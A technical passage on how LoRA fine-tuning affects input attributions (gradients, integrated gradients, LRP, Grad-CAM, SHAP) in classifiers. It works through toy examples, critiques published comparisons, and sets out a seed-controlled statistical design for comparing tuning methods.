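Before training, the matrix is $W_0$ and the gradient arriving from the later layers is $\delta_0$. After training, the matrix is $W_0 + sBA$, with $s = \alpha/r$, and the arriving gradient is $\delta_1$. The input gradient has therefore changed by

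$$\underbrace{s A^\top B^\top \delta_1}_{\text{direct}} \; + \; \underbrace{W_0^\top (\delta_1 - \delta_0)}_{\text{indirect}}.$$

The direct term is a linear combination of the $r$ rows of $A$, so at rank 1 it is a multiple of the same vector for every input. The indirect term has no such limit, because $W_0$ usually has full rank. It can be large even if every later weight stays fixed, since the later layers are nonlinear and now receive a different $h$. In practice, the later layers of a LoRA classifier usually have their own updates and the head is new, which also changes $\delta$.

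For a layer in the middle of the network, let $J$ be the matrix of slopes of that layer's input with respect to the network's input. Updates to earlier layers change it from $J_0$ to $J_1$, and the total change becomes

$$s J_1^\top A^\top B^\top \delta_1 + (J_1 - J_0)^\top W_0^\top \delta_1 + J_0^\top W_0^\top (\delta_1 - \delta_0).$$

(The split isn't unique. Using $\delta_0$ in the direct term and adjusting the others gives the same total, so a claim that some percentage of the change is "direct" depends on the grouping.)

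The indirect part can dominate when a network is close to switching between two pieces of evidence. Suppose $W_0$ is the identity, the score is the larger of $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the input is (1, 0.9). The score is 1 and the gradient is (1, 0). A rank-1 update that adds $0.2x_2$ to $h_2$ raises the score by only 8%, to 1.08, but changes the gradient to (0, 1.2), moving all the credit from the first feature to the second. The direct term accounts for (0, 0.2) of the gradient's change of (−1, 1.2), and the indirect term accounts for the remaining (−1, 1).

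### What the rank limits

Even a rank-1 update can change attributions in many directions across a dataset. Suppose $W_0$ is the 768 by 768 identity matrix and the score is the sum of the positive parts of the 768 hidden values. Suppose also that there are 768 inputs, each with one entry at −0.1, in a different position each time, and the rest at −1. Before the update, every hidden value is negative, so every gradient is zero. A suitable rank-1 update raises all the hidden values by 0.2 on each of these inputs. This switches on exactly one unit per input, a different one each time, so the 768 gradient changes are linearly independent.

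In a linear model there are no switches, but the rank is a weaker limit than it looks there as well. Let the $K$ logits be $z = VWx$, where the head $V$ is fixed and has rank $K$. The input gradients of the logits are the rows of $VW$, the same for every input. To change them by any chosen matrix $D$ with $K$ rows, use

$$\Delta W = V^\top (V V^\top)^{-1} D.$$

Multiplying by $V$ gives exactly $D$, and the rank of $\Delta W$ is at most $K$. A two-class linear classifier therefore needs only rank 2 to reach any pair of gradients, or rank 1 if only the difference between the logits matters, so the usual ranks of 8 or 16 do not restrict it. With 1,000 classes and rank 8, however, all 1,000 gradient changes must lie in the same eight-dimensional space. This assumes that $A$ can be chosen freely. If $A$ stays at its random starting value, the rows of $D$ must be combinations of the rows of $A$.

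In *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, Zeng and Lee (2023) prove that, under a mild assumption, LoRA can make a fully connected nonlinear network represent any smaller target network if the rank is at least the network's width times the target's depth divided by the network's depth. For a transformer and a target of the same size, a rank of half the embedding size is enough, or 384 for a model with 768-dimensional embeddings like BERT's. If the match is exact, the input gradients also match, since they depend only on the function. These ranks are enough for any such target, and an ordinary classification task may need a much lower rank. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't address which weights training finds, which may matter more for attributions.

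### Two features and one training example

Suppose we train a linear score $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ on one example, the input (1, 1) with target score 1. Both weights start at zero, and we minimize the squared error by gradient descent with small steps. Any weights that add up to 1 fit the example perfectly.

Under full fine-tuning, every gradient is a multiple of (1, 1), so the weights stay equal and end at (0.5, 0.5). In rank-1 LoRA with $s = 1$ and $A$ fixed at (0.8, 0.2), training changes only $B$, here a single number that starts at zero. The weights are always $B$ times (0.8, 0.2). The score reaches 1 when $B$ does, so the weights end at (0.8, 0.2). If $A$ is fixed at (0.2, 0.8) instead, they end at (0.2, 0.8).

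All three models score 1, and their attributions are exact. Since the model is linear and both inputs equal 1, the gradient, integrated gradients from a zero baseline, occlusion, Shapley values and basic LRP all return the weights. The cosine similarity between attributions is 0.857 for either LoRA run and full fine-tuning, but 0.471 for the two LoRA runs. Someone who compared one LoRA run with one fully fine-tuned model might think the method caused the disagreement, when most of it comes from the random $A$.

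The general mechanism is the multiplication by $A_0^\top A_0$ that appears in the first step of LoRA training. *LoRA-GA²* (2026) contains a proof that if $A$ stays frozen, the same multiplication applies to every later step:

$$W_T - W_0 = -\eta s^2 \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} G_t A_0^\top A_0,$$

where $G_t$ is the full gradient of the loss at step $t$. In the example, $A_0^\top A_0$ turns (1, 1) into (0.8, 0.2). *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (2026) describes LoRA with a frozen $A$ as full fine-tuning with randomly perturbed gradients, and extends this to ordinary LoRA up to an error of order $\eta^3$. *LoRA-GA²* makes a similar extension, but only over a short horizon.

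Training $A$ can matter a lot over a whole run. *LoRA-Pro* (2024) shows that training both matrices amounts to full fine-tuning with a gradient of rank at most $2r$. The extra term comes from the change in $A$, and in the example it points along (1, 1), as in full fine-tuning. Both entries of $A$ grow by the same amount, so their difference stays at 0.6. If $S$ is their sum, $S^2 - 2B^2$ also stays constant, at 1. Training stops when $BS = 1$, which gives $S = \sqrt{2}$ and weights of (0.712, 0.288). These weights are closer to those from full fine-tuning but still lean toward $A$'s starting direction. Starting $A$ ten times smaller, at (0.08, 0.02), makes it move much further relative to its size and nearly erases the remaining difference from full fine-tuning.

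| Training | Final weights | Cosine with full fine-tuning | Cosine with mirror-image run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |
| LoRA, A fixed at (0.8, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.857 | 0.471 |
| LoRA, A trained from (0.8, 0.2) | (0.712, 0.288) | 0.921 | 0.695 |
| LoRA, A trained from (0.08, 0.02) | (0.525, 0.475) | 0.999 | 0.995 |

Adjusting the gradients while $A$ stays frozen doesn't have this effect. *LoRA-FA* (2023) proposes choosing the low-rank gradient closest to the full gradient, but in this example every gradient available at rank 1 is a multiple of $A$.

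Raising the rank helps on average. At rank 2, with (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) as the two frozen rows of $A$, training ends at exactly (0.5, 0.5). This depends on the symmetry of the rows as well as their number, since with (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.3) training ends at about (0.73, 0.27). Agreement with full fine-tuning depends on how close $A_0^\top A_0$ is to a multiple of the identity. For one training example with $n$ features and a frozen random $A$ with independent normal entries, the expected cosine with full fine-tuning is roughly $1/\sqrt{1 + n/r}$. For 768 features, this is 0.10 at rank 8, 0.28 at rank 64 and only 0.71 at rank 768. The cosine between two seeds is about the square of this value.

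The theory for trained networks gives little reassurance at practical ranks. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025), a review, reports a bound on how much the kernels of LoRA and full fine-tuning differ, where a kernel describes how a small training step on one example changes the output on another. With $N$ examples and an error of $\epsilon$, the failure probability is at most $4N^2\exp(-(\epsilon^2 - \epsilon^3)r/4)$. This limit falls as the rank $r$ rises, but for 1,000 examples and any $\epsilon$ below 1, it stays above 1, and so guarantees nothing, until the rank passes about 410.

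Real classifiers should agree better than these figures suggest, for two reasons. First, all the runs start from the same pretrained weights. If the weights in the example begin at (0.4, 0.4), training only has to add 0.2 to the score, and the two LoRA runs end with a cosine of 0.972. Second, real training sets contain many examples. Adding the input (1, −1) with target 0 makes (0.5, 0.5) the only perfect fit, which LoRA can reach if $A$ is trainable but not if $A$ is frozen at (0.8, 0.2). Disagreement can remain only in directions that the training inputs leave undetermined, and the number of such directions in a pretrained text or image classifier has to be measured.

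Choosing the starting directions from the data would remove the arbitrary part of the example. *LoRA-GA²* does something similar. It takes 64 trial steps with full gradients, averages them, restores the pretrained weights, and starts $A$ and $B$ along the strongest directions of the average. In the two-feature case, that direction is (1, 1). On seven image-classification tasks with a CLIP vision transformer, its accuracy averaged 91.16%, compared with 89.08% for ordinary LoRA. The experiments didn't test the prediction that attributions would agree more between seeds.

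Matching labels constrain attributions even less than matching scores do. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) prove that for any binary classifier there is another that predicts the same label everywhere but has almost arbitrary gradients, except near the decision boundary. They take an unrelated bounded function and, within each decision region, add a constant that makes its sign match the label, which leaves the gradient unchanged. Trained networks show a milder version of the problem. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) found that their gradient-based interpretations can differ between seeds.

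### How each attribution method responds

The plain gradient and input times gradient depend on the slope at a single point, so they are the most sensitive to switches and flat regions. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises to 1 and then stays flat, to show that the gradient can be zero for an input that matters. If $x = 2$ and is multiplied by a trained weight, raising that weight from 0.45 to 0.6 raises the score from 0.9 to 1 but drops the gradient from 0.45 to 0. The integrated gradients attribution, computed from a zero baseline, only changes from 0.9 to 1.

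That stability comes from completeness, the property that integrated gradients add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. Two tuned classifiers with equal scores on both the input and the baseline must have equal totals. Completeness doesn't determine how the total is divided, as the 0.5/0.5 and 0.8/0.2 splits above illustrate, or the sign of any individual score. The totals can differ when the classifiers score the baseline differently. If two classifiers both give a review a logit of 2, but give the empty baseline 0 and −1, their attributions add up to 2 and 3. Averaging along the path also doesn't keep the attribution stable when an update changes the slopes along the whole path. In the earlier example with the larger of two hidden values, integrated gradients change from (1, 0) to (0, 1.08).

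Occlusion and Shapley values don't use gradients, so flat regions don't affect them in the same way, but they are sensitive to how the classifier behaves on incomplete inputs. The (0.8, 0.2) model equals the (0.5, 0.5) model plus $0.3(x_1 - x_2)$. This extra term is zero on the complete input (1, 1), so it didn't affect the training loss, but it becomes 0.3 when $x_2$ is missing and −0.3 when $x_1$ is missing. Similarly, training on complete sentences may do little to constrain how a LoRA update changes the classifier's output on sentences with words removed.

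With Grad-CAM, updates before the chosen layer change that layer's activations, and updates in any layer can change the gradients, though sometimes only indirectly. Attention rollout is computed from the attention weights, so updates to the matrices that produce those weights change it directly. Updates to a value or feed-forward matrix change it only through the attention weights of later layers. In the last layer, such an update has no effect on rollout, however much it changes the prediction.

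LRP depends on intermediate values inside the network. In the version that You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, describe for linear layers, input $i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i W_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k W_{kj} + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\sum_k x_k W_{kj}\right)}\, R_j,$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the weight from input $i$ to output $j$ and $\varepsilon$ is a small stabiliser that prevents division by zero. Positive-part rules drop the negative contributions and share the relevance among the rest. Both make LRP sensitive to how a network arranges its arithmetic, which for LoRA includes the choice between merged and separate weights.

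### Merged and unmerged updates

Before merging, a LoRA layer has two branches. One computes $W_0x$ and the other computes $Ax$, multiplies it by $sB$ and adds the result. Merging replaces both with the single matrix $W_0 + sBA$. The function is the same up to rounding, and so is the gradient:

$$W_0^\top\delta + sA^\top(B^\top\delta) = (W_0 + sBA)^\top\delta.$$

Integrated gradients are computed from gradients, and occlusion and Shapley values from outputs, so merging doesn't change them either. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance, meaning that two networks that compute the same function should receive the same attributions. They say LRP violates it because LRP propagates finite differences in place of gradients, and the chain rule holds for gradients but generally fails for finite differences.

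You et al. give an example using the product $x_1x_2x_3$ at (2, 3, 4) and the rule that splits a product's relevance equally. The inputs receive 6, 6 and 12 if the product is computed as $(x_1x_2)x_3$, but 12, 6 and 6 if it is computed as $x_1(x_2x_3)$. Leave-one-out, their name for occlusion, gives each input 24 in both cases.

The same thing can happen with a LoRA layer. Let the input be (1, 1), $W_0 = (0.5, 0.5)$, $A = (2, -1)$, $B = 0.2$ and $s = 1$. The merged weights are (0.9, 0.3) and the score is 1.2. In the table, adding the two branches counts as a single linear step.

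| Method | Merged | Unmerged |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion, Shapley values | (0.9, 0.3) | (0.9, 0.3) |
| LRP without a stabiliser | (0.9, 0.3) | (0.9, 0.3) |
| LRP with ε = 0.25 | (0.74, 0.25) | (0.68, 0.28) |
| LRP, positive parts only | (0.9, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.5) |

The stabiliser absorbs some relevance at every linear step, and the unmerged branch has one more step than the merged layer. The positive-part rule gives all of the LoRA branch's 0.2 to the first feature, because the second contributes −1 to $Ax$. After merging, that negative contribution only reduces a weight that stays positive, so the rule no longer discards it. Even with a tiny stabiliser, the merged and unmerged attributions can differ substantially. With $A = (1, -1)$ and $B = 0.3$, the branch's output on (1, 1) is zero, so the unmerged attribution is essentially (0.5, 0.5) for any small $\varepsilon$,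 while the merged one is essentially (0.8, 0.2).

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, showed that a positive-part rule can badly misattribute relevance. They arranged four images in a grid and connected the output to only one of them. They then inserted a layer with two extra neurons, which collected the activations from the disconnected images with opposite signs and cancelled in the next layer. The function was unchanged, but LRP now assigned nearly all of the relevance to images that could not affect the output. The network was VGG19, an image classifier without LoRA, and the construction was deliberately adversarial. But a LoRA branch also adds a path where large positive and negative contributions can cancel.

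The standard remedy is canonization, which rewrites a network in an equivalent form that suits the LRP rules. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) identifies chained linear operations, such as batch normalisation next to a convolution, as one cause of the problem. According to *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), canonization usually focuses on batch normalisation and skip connections. Merging a LoRA update canonizes the LoRA branch, so anyone using LRP to compare a LoRA classifier with a fully fine-tuned one should merge first.

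The choice of LRP rule for attention also affects how much merging matters. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and sends no relevance through the query and key matrices that produce them, so merging updates to those matrices makes no difference. AttnLRP does send relevance through them, so merging can change its attributions. You et al. found that CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out in BERT classifiers for film reviews, particularly when they applied it to the middle and later layers.

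### Faults in the attribution code

Some apparent effects of LoRA come from programming errors, the simplest of which is leaving dropout on after training. Dropout sets a random share of values to zero during training and scales up the rest, and LoRA layers often have their own dropout before $A$. If it stays on, repeated attributions of the same input differ. With a dropout rate of 0.1 and the (0.8, 0.2) model, the first feature's score would be 0.89 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. Merging removes the LoRA branch and its dropout, so a comparison of merged and unmerged weights would show a difference caused by dropout. Switching the model to evaluation mode fixes this, and computing the attribution for one input twice is enough to check.

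Missing input gradients are more likely under LoRA than under full fine-tuning. Text attribution usually needs the gradient with respect to the token embeddings. Under full fine-tuning the embedding matrix is trainable, so the software tracks gradients from the embeddings onwards. Under LoRA the matrix is typically frozen, and tracking may begin only at the first LoRA matrix. The same attribution code can then stop with an error or return no gradient, and a script that fills gaps with zeros would produce a blank attribution. The engineer has to turn on gradients for the embedding vectors explicitly, but the weights can stay frozen because gradients still pass through frozen matrices.

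Running the frozen branch without gradient tracking, perhaps to save memory, is a worse fault. The result is then only the direct term, $sA^\top B^\top\delta$. In the example with merged weights of (0.9, 0.3), this would be (0.4, −0.2), which has the wrong sign for the second feature.

*Deep Model Explainability*, a chapter of an online book on credit scoring, includes code that avoids the first two faults. It puts the model in evaluation mode and enables gradients on the inputs along the integrated-gradients path. It also checks completeness. For a small network that predicts loan default, the attributions added up to 2.5740 and the difference in scores was 2.5803, a relative error of 0.24%. The chapter advises using more steps if the gap exceeds a few percent. A gap that persists or changes from run to run is more likely to come from a fault such as active dropout. The check can't detect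 that the LoRA update wasn't loaded, because the untuned model's attributions also add up correctly. Comparing the score inside the attribution code with the classifier's normal output would catch that mistake.

With QLoRA, merging can change the function the classifier computes. The update is trained with the rounded weights, so adding it to the original unrounded weights produces a slightly different classifier. Adding it to the rounded weights and keeping the sum at higher precision preserves the function, but rounding the sum to 4 bits again can change it. For example, if the permitted values near a weight of 0.5 are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, an update of 0.04 is rounded away and an update of 0.06 becomes 0.1. When the function changes, the attributions from any method can change too, including those from implementation-invariant methods.

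A comparison of outputs before and after merging should cover many inputs, including some with features removed. If the permitted values are multiples of 0.25, rounding turns the weights (0.8, 0.2) into (0.75, 0.25). The score for (1, 1) is still exactly 1, so the difference appears only when one of the features is removed.

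## Whether differently tuned models rely on the same inputs

Comparing a single LoRA model with a single fully fine-tuned one can be misleading because, as the two-feature example shows, the seed alone can cause much of their disagreement. Most published comparisons of attributions have this weakness. They are also limited in other ways. The one that scores agreement between LoRA and full fine-tuning studies a generator, not a classifier, and the one on text classifiers compares explanations only visually.

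### Building rules and generated scripts

In *LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales*, Shi, Dang and colleagues tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model to translate building regulations into Python scripts, one each with full fine-tuning, LoRA and QLoRA. They explained each script by occlusion, removing one word of the rule at a time and scoring it by how much the log-probability of the whole script fell. They skipped common words such as "the". One rule, for example, requires drainage pumps to cope with at least 150 millimetres of storm water per hour. If the script becomes less probable without "150", that word gets a positive score.

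The average cosine similarities over the 79 test rules were 0.451 for LoRA and QLoRA, 0.293 for LoRA and full fine-tuning, and 0.288 for QLoRA and full fine-tuning. In paired t-tests and Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which compare two measurements on the same items, the average for LoRA and QLoRA was significantly higher than each of the other two (p < 0.001), which did not differ significantly from each other. Shi and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning produces statistically different attributions from PEFT.

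The tests treat the 79 rules as the sample, so they show only that these three trained models would probably rank the same way on other, similar rules. A claim about tuning methods requires a sample of training runs, and the paper reports no repeated seeds. *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics* (2025) notes that word scores are sensitive to the randomness of training. If the tuning method made no difference and the three models differed only by chance, one pair would still have the highest agreement, and a third of the time it would be LoRA and QLoRA. Testing more rules would lower the p-value but would not change that one-in-three chance.

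The closeness of 0.288 and 0.293 is not conclusive, because a single unusual fully fine-tuned run would produce the same pattern. The LoRA and QLoRA runs may also have shared a seed, and therefore the random starting values of $A$, which could make them agree more than two independent LoRA runs would.

The absolute level of the scores is also hard to interpret. Shi and colleagues take a cosine near 0 to mean that two models focus on unrelated words, but this holds only if the scores average about zero. If removing a word usually makes the script less probable, most scores are positive, and even unrelated lists point partly in the same direction. For two long, independent lists whose entries have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the cosine is about

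$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

A mean of 0.64 standard deviations is enough to give 0.29. Pearson correlation subtracts each list's mean first and so avoids this problem.

The paper also compares a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral, both tuned with QLoRA. Their average cosine was 0.355 on 15 rules. Although these models differ in size and pretraining, they agreed more than the LoRA and fully fine-tuned versions of the same LLaMA did on the 79 rules. This could mean that the tuning method matters more than the choice of pretrained model, which would be surprising, but noise from single training runs and the small sample of rules could also explain it.

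The models also differed in performance. Full fine-tuning produced the scripts most similar to the references, followed by LoRA and then QLoRA, so some of the disagreement may reflect how well each model learned the task. The paper doesn't report the LoRA rank, so it's hard to judge whether a better-configured LoRA run would have matched full fine-tuning.

Shi and colleagues also describe the fully fine-tuned model's attributions as more focused, but they display only three rules as evidence. In one, all three models highlighted similar phrases, such as "vertical bends". In the other two, the fully fine-tuned model concentrated on a few terms while LoRA and QLoRA spread the importance over more words. The displays use one colour scale for all three models, with the deepest red for the highest score from any model, so the scores (10, 2, 2) and (5, 1, 1) would look quite different although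 they are equally concentrated. The researchers could have tested the claim on all 79 rules by normalising each model's scores for each rule and computing their entropy, which measures how evenly the scores are spread.

They suggest that diffuse attribution might indicate uncertainty. But it might equally mean that the model uses more of the rule, in which case diffuse attribution is correct.

With whole scripts, the scores also reflect coding style, such as variable names, which has no counterpart in a classifier. A word can get a high score because it changes how the script is written, even if it doesn't change what the script checks.

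### Tweets about medicines

In *A computationally efficient biomedical text processing framework for pharmacovigilance*, Rezaei, Safi Samghabadi and colleagues (2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in text classifiers. They trained BERT, its compact version DistilBERT, and RoBERTa on tweets about the side effects of medicines, from a collection of 3,937. The three labels are diseases (cancer, diabetes and high blood pressure), although they describe the task as detecting adverse drug reactions. They applied LoRA with rank 8 only to the attention mechanism.

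BERT's accuracy was 98.64% with full fine-tuning and 98.47% with LoRA, a difference of about one tweet in a test set of roughly 590. DistilBERT scored 98.64% and 98.30%. RoBERTa did better with LoRA, scoring 98.13% against 96.95% with full fine-tuning. A linear classifier using only counts of words and word pairs reached about 96%, so classifying most of these tweets takes little understanding of context.

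The researchers applied SHAP and showed the results for selected tweets, without an agreement score or repeated seeds. One set of pictures shows BERT without LoRA on a cancer tweet and DistilBERT with LoRA on a diabetes tweet. These differ in model, tuning method and text, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one of the three. Only RoBERTa appears both with and without LoRA in that set. Another set shows all three models in both versions.

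Rezaei and colleagues' written conclusions are hard to reconcile. They say that LoRA makes importance "substantially more focused across all models", but also that it spreads RoBERTa's importance more evenly over several words. Both could be true if LoRA shifted importance away from irrelevant tokens such as "rt", the mark of a retweet, and divided it among several drug names and symptoms. Measuring the share of importance on irrelevant tokens, and separately how evenly the rest is spread, would show whether that happened.

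Even then, higher scores for drug names would show that the explanations are plausible but not that they are faithful, because a fully fine-tuned classifier may really use "rt". A finding that LoRA classifiers depend less on such tokens would be useful, but someone would have to test for it by deleting "rt" from many tweets and comparing the changes in each classifier's output.

Like "Funny, not bad", some of the tweets contain more than one clue that is sufficient on its own. One has both "Rituxan", a cancer drug, and the word "cancer", and another has "Losartan" and "High BP". A comparison on this dataset with agreement scores and several seeds would be informative, but none seems to exist for these classifiers.

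### Chest X-rays before and after unfreezing the backbone

Elangovan and Ting's *When Fine-Tuning Changes the Evidence* (2026) examines whether heat maps change when training moves from a frozen backbone to full fine-tuning. Neither stage used LoRA. Their position paper, *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (2026), gives figures for the same design. They trained three convolutional networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes: normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity. The backbone stayed frozen for the first ten epochs (passes through the training data). They then unfroze layers and trained for ten more epochs.

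They compared heat maps from epoch 8 with heat maps from epoch 19, using two variants of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights each position in a feature map by its own gradient, while Grad-CAM++ uses higher-order gradients for its weights. For each image, they normalised the two heat maps, kept the areas scoring above 0.2, and computed the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area kept in both maps divided by the area kept in either. They also computed the correlation between the complete heat maps. The table gives both measures, averaged over images with extra weight for rare classes.

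| Network | LayerCAM IoU | LayerCAM correlation | Grad-CAM++ IoU | Grad-CAM++ correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.220 | 0.643 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.368 | 0.690 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.403 | 0.383 | 0.506 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network by IoU under LayerCAM, while DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++. Because the ranking changes, Elangovan and Ting argue that any claim that a network's explanations are stable should name the attribution method. ResNet50V2 is the least stable by IoU under both methods, which they describe as a universal failure.

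Under both heat-map methods, correlation ranks the networks in the reverse order to IoU, with ResNet50V2 first. The ranking therefore depends even more on the similarity measure than on the heat-map method.

The size of the marked areas may explain the conflict. A threshold as low as 0.2 can mark most of an image, and areas that large overlap even if the heat maps have little in common. Two unrelated areas that each cover 80% of an image have an expected IoU of about 0.67. Conversely, if a marked area shrinks to half its size around the same centre, the IoU is only 0.5 even though the peak hasn't moved. ResNet50V2's Grad-CAM++ maps became much more concentrated after unfreezing, so its low IoU may partly reflect this sharpening rather than a move to different evidence.

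To stop changed predictions from affecting the comparison, Elangovan and Ting kept only the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. The two stages were still not equivalent. The area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones, rose from about 0.97 to above 0.99, and confidence may have risen on images that were already correct. The later network had also trained for eleven more epochs. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) found that word attributions in a text classifier drift between epochs and often settle before validation accuracy peaks. A control network with its backbone frozen until epoch 19 would show how much further training of the head alone changes the chest X-ray heat maps.

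The differences between networks were statistically significant, but the tests appear to treat images as the sample, so they don't show whether the ranking would hold if the networks were retrained. Elangovan and Ting hypothesize that dense connections make heat maps more consistent across attribution methods. They recommend using at least two such methods to support any claim of stability. Their table is a good reason to use at least two similarity measures as well.

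### Isolating the tuning method

Experiments on CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions, show why a fair comparison must control for how well each model is trained. In *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*, Xia (2026) trained 80 image classifiers with LoRA or full fine-tuning, using the same four learning rates for both methods and five seeds on each of two datasets. Xia used entropy to measure how widely the classification token spreads its attention over the image. The evidence therefore covers LoRA in classifiers, but it concerns attention rather than attribution.

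On satellite images, full fine-tuning raised the entropy by 1.83% at the lowest learning rate and reduced it by 3.99% at the highest. LoRA raised it by 0.68% to 1.50% at every rate. Someone who tested only the lowest rate would therefore conclude that both methods broaden attention, even though they have opposite effects at the highest rate.

Comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning at the same learning rate can still be misleading. On photographs of pet breeds, LoRA's attention hardly changed at the lowest rate because the classifier had barely learned the task, reaching only 19.13% validation accuracy. At the highest rate it reached 91.91%, slightly above full fine-tuning's best result of 91.20%. It makes more sense to choose each method's learning rate separately, by validation accuracy, and then report results at nearby rates as a check.

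Xia (2026) chose the rates this way in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*. On the satellite images, entropy then rose by almost the same amount, 0.99% with full fine-tuning and 0.98% with LoRA. Yet the fully fine-tuned models kept 41.2% of CLIP's original accuracy on an unrelated set of images, while the LoRA models kept 86.4%. Two models with equal entropy can also attend to different places, because attention fixed on the top left corner has the same entropy as attention fixed on the bottom right. To find out whether two models rely on the same inputs, researchers have to compare their scores feature by feature.

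The comparison should therefore start from one pretrained model and give both methods the same training examples and the same kind of head. Because a new head can itself cause differences, a useful variant is to train one head on the frozen backbone, copy it into every model and keep it fixed. Any remaining disagreement then comes from changes inside the backbone.

The models' accuracies should match to within a margin set in advance, such as half a point. All runs should use the same stopping rule, and the attributions at neighbouring epochs should be checked for drift. It also helps to record how far each model has moved from the pretrained one, because LoRA might preserve the original attributions simply by changing the model less. *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (2026) found that, in pathology classifiers that keep adapting after deployment,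 explanations changed more when the adaptation was stronger.

All the attributions should explain the same quantity, such as the logit of the correct class. Explaining each model's predicted class would compare evidence for different labels whenever the models disagree. Restricting the comparison to inputs that every model gets right also avoids this, but it discards the hard cases. Ten models with 95% accuracy and independent errors would all be right on only 60% of inputs. Real models share many errors, so fewer inputs would be discarded, but it's better to report results with and without the restriction.

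The baseline and other settings should also be the same across models. For sampling-based methods such as SHAP, researchers should compute the attribution twice for the same model. If the agreement score between those two runs is only 0.90, some of the disagreement between models is due to sampling noise.

### Agreement within and between methods

Suppose researchers train several models with each method and compute the attribution agreement for every pair. Let $W_L$ be the average for pairs of LoRA models, $W_F$ the average for pairs of fully fine-tuned models and $B$ the average for mixed pairs. The disagreement due to the tuning method is

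$$D = \frac{W_L + W_F}{2} - B.$$

In a hypothetical case, LoRA models agree with each other at 0.50, fully fine-tuned models at 0.60 and mixed pairs at 0.48. Then $D = 0.55 - 0.48 = 0.07$. Mixed pairs fall 0.52 short of perfect agreement, and 0.45 of that is the average shortfall between seeds of the same method. Both within-method figures are necessary because the gap would be 0.02 if mixed pairs were compared only with LoRA pairs, and 0.12 if they were compared only with fully fine-tuned pairs.

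There is a geometric reason for averaging the two. Scale every attribution for one input to length 1, and let $m_L$ and $m_F$ be the average attributions over many runs of each method. For independent runs, the expected agreements are $W_L = |m_L|^2$, $W_F = |m_F|^2$ and $B = m_L \cdot m_F$. It follows that

$$|m_L - m_F|^2 = W_L + W_F - 2B = 2D.$$

So $D$ is half the squared distance between the two average attributions, and it is zero when they are equal, however much individual runs vary. The cosine between the averages is $B/\sqrt{W_L W_F}$, or 0.88 in the invented example. The cosine between the attributions of a typical LoRA model and a typical fully fine-tuned model is only 0.48, but most of this difference disappears when the attributions are averaged over seeds.

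The missing seeds also make Shi and colleagues' result hard to interpret. Suppose 0.451 stands in for the agreement between two LoRA runs, and 0.293 is the agreement between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Then $D$ would be about 0.03 if two fully fine-tuned runs agreed at 0.20, and about 0.33 if they agreed at 0.80. The published figures are therefore compatible with either a negligible or a large effect of the tuning method.

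Plotting agreement for each pair of runs can show structure that an average hides. A within-method average of 0.50 could mean that every pair agrees at about 0.50, or that the runs fall into two groups, with high agreement inside each group and almost none between them. *EvoXplain* (2025) provides a framework for examining whether a model's explanations remain consistent across retraining, which could reveal such groups.

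A permutation test can then estimate whether $D$ is larger than chance would produce. The test keeps the attributions fixed, reassigns the labels "LoRA" and "full fine-tuning" among the training runs, and recomputes $D$ for every split into equal groups. The p-value is the share of splits with a $D$ at least as large as the real one. If 3 of 126 splits, including the real one, have a $D$ of at least 0.07, the p-value is 3/126, or about 0.024.

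The number of seeds sets a floor on the p-value:

| Runs per method | Distinct splits | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 126 | 0.008 |

With three seeds per method, even a perfect separation can't reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Adding inputs makes each agreement score more precise but doesn't lower the smallest possible p-value. Counting pairs of runs instead of runs doesn't lower it either, because the pairs aren't independent. Five runs for each of two methods produce 45 pairs, but each run appears in nine of them. Xia similarly resamples 16 training configurations instead of treating 48 runs as independent.

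The simplest design uses a different seed for every run. If a LoRA run and a fully fine-tuned run share a seed, they may agree more because they have the same data order and initial head. This would raise $B$ and make the tuning method look less important. Researchers who want shared seeds can leave those pairs out of $B$ and swap labels only within each pair in the permutation test. This version needs at least six shared seeds to reach p < 0.05, because five allow only 16 distinct arrangements and a smallest p-value of 0.0625.

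## Whether attributions survive retraining

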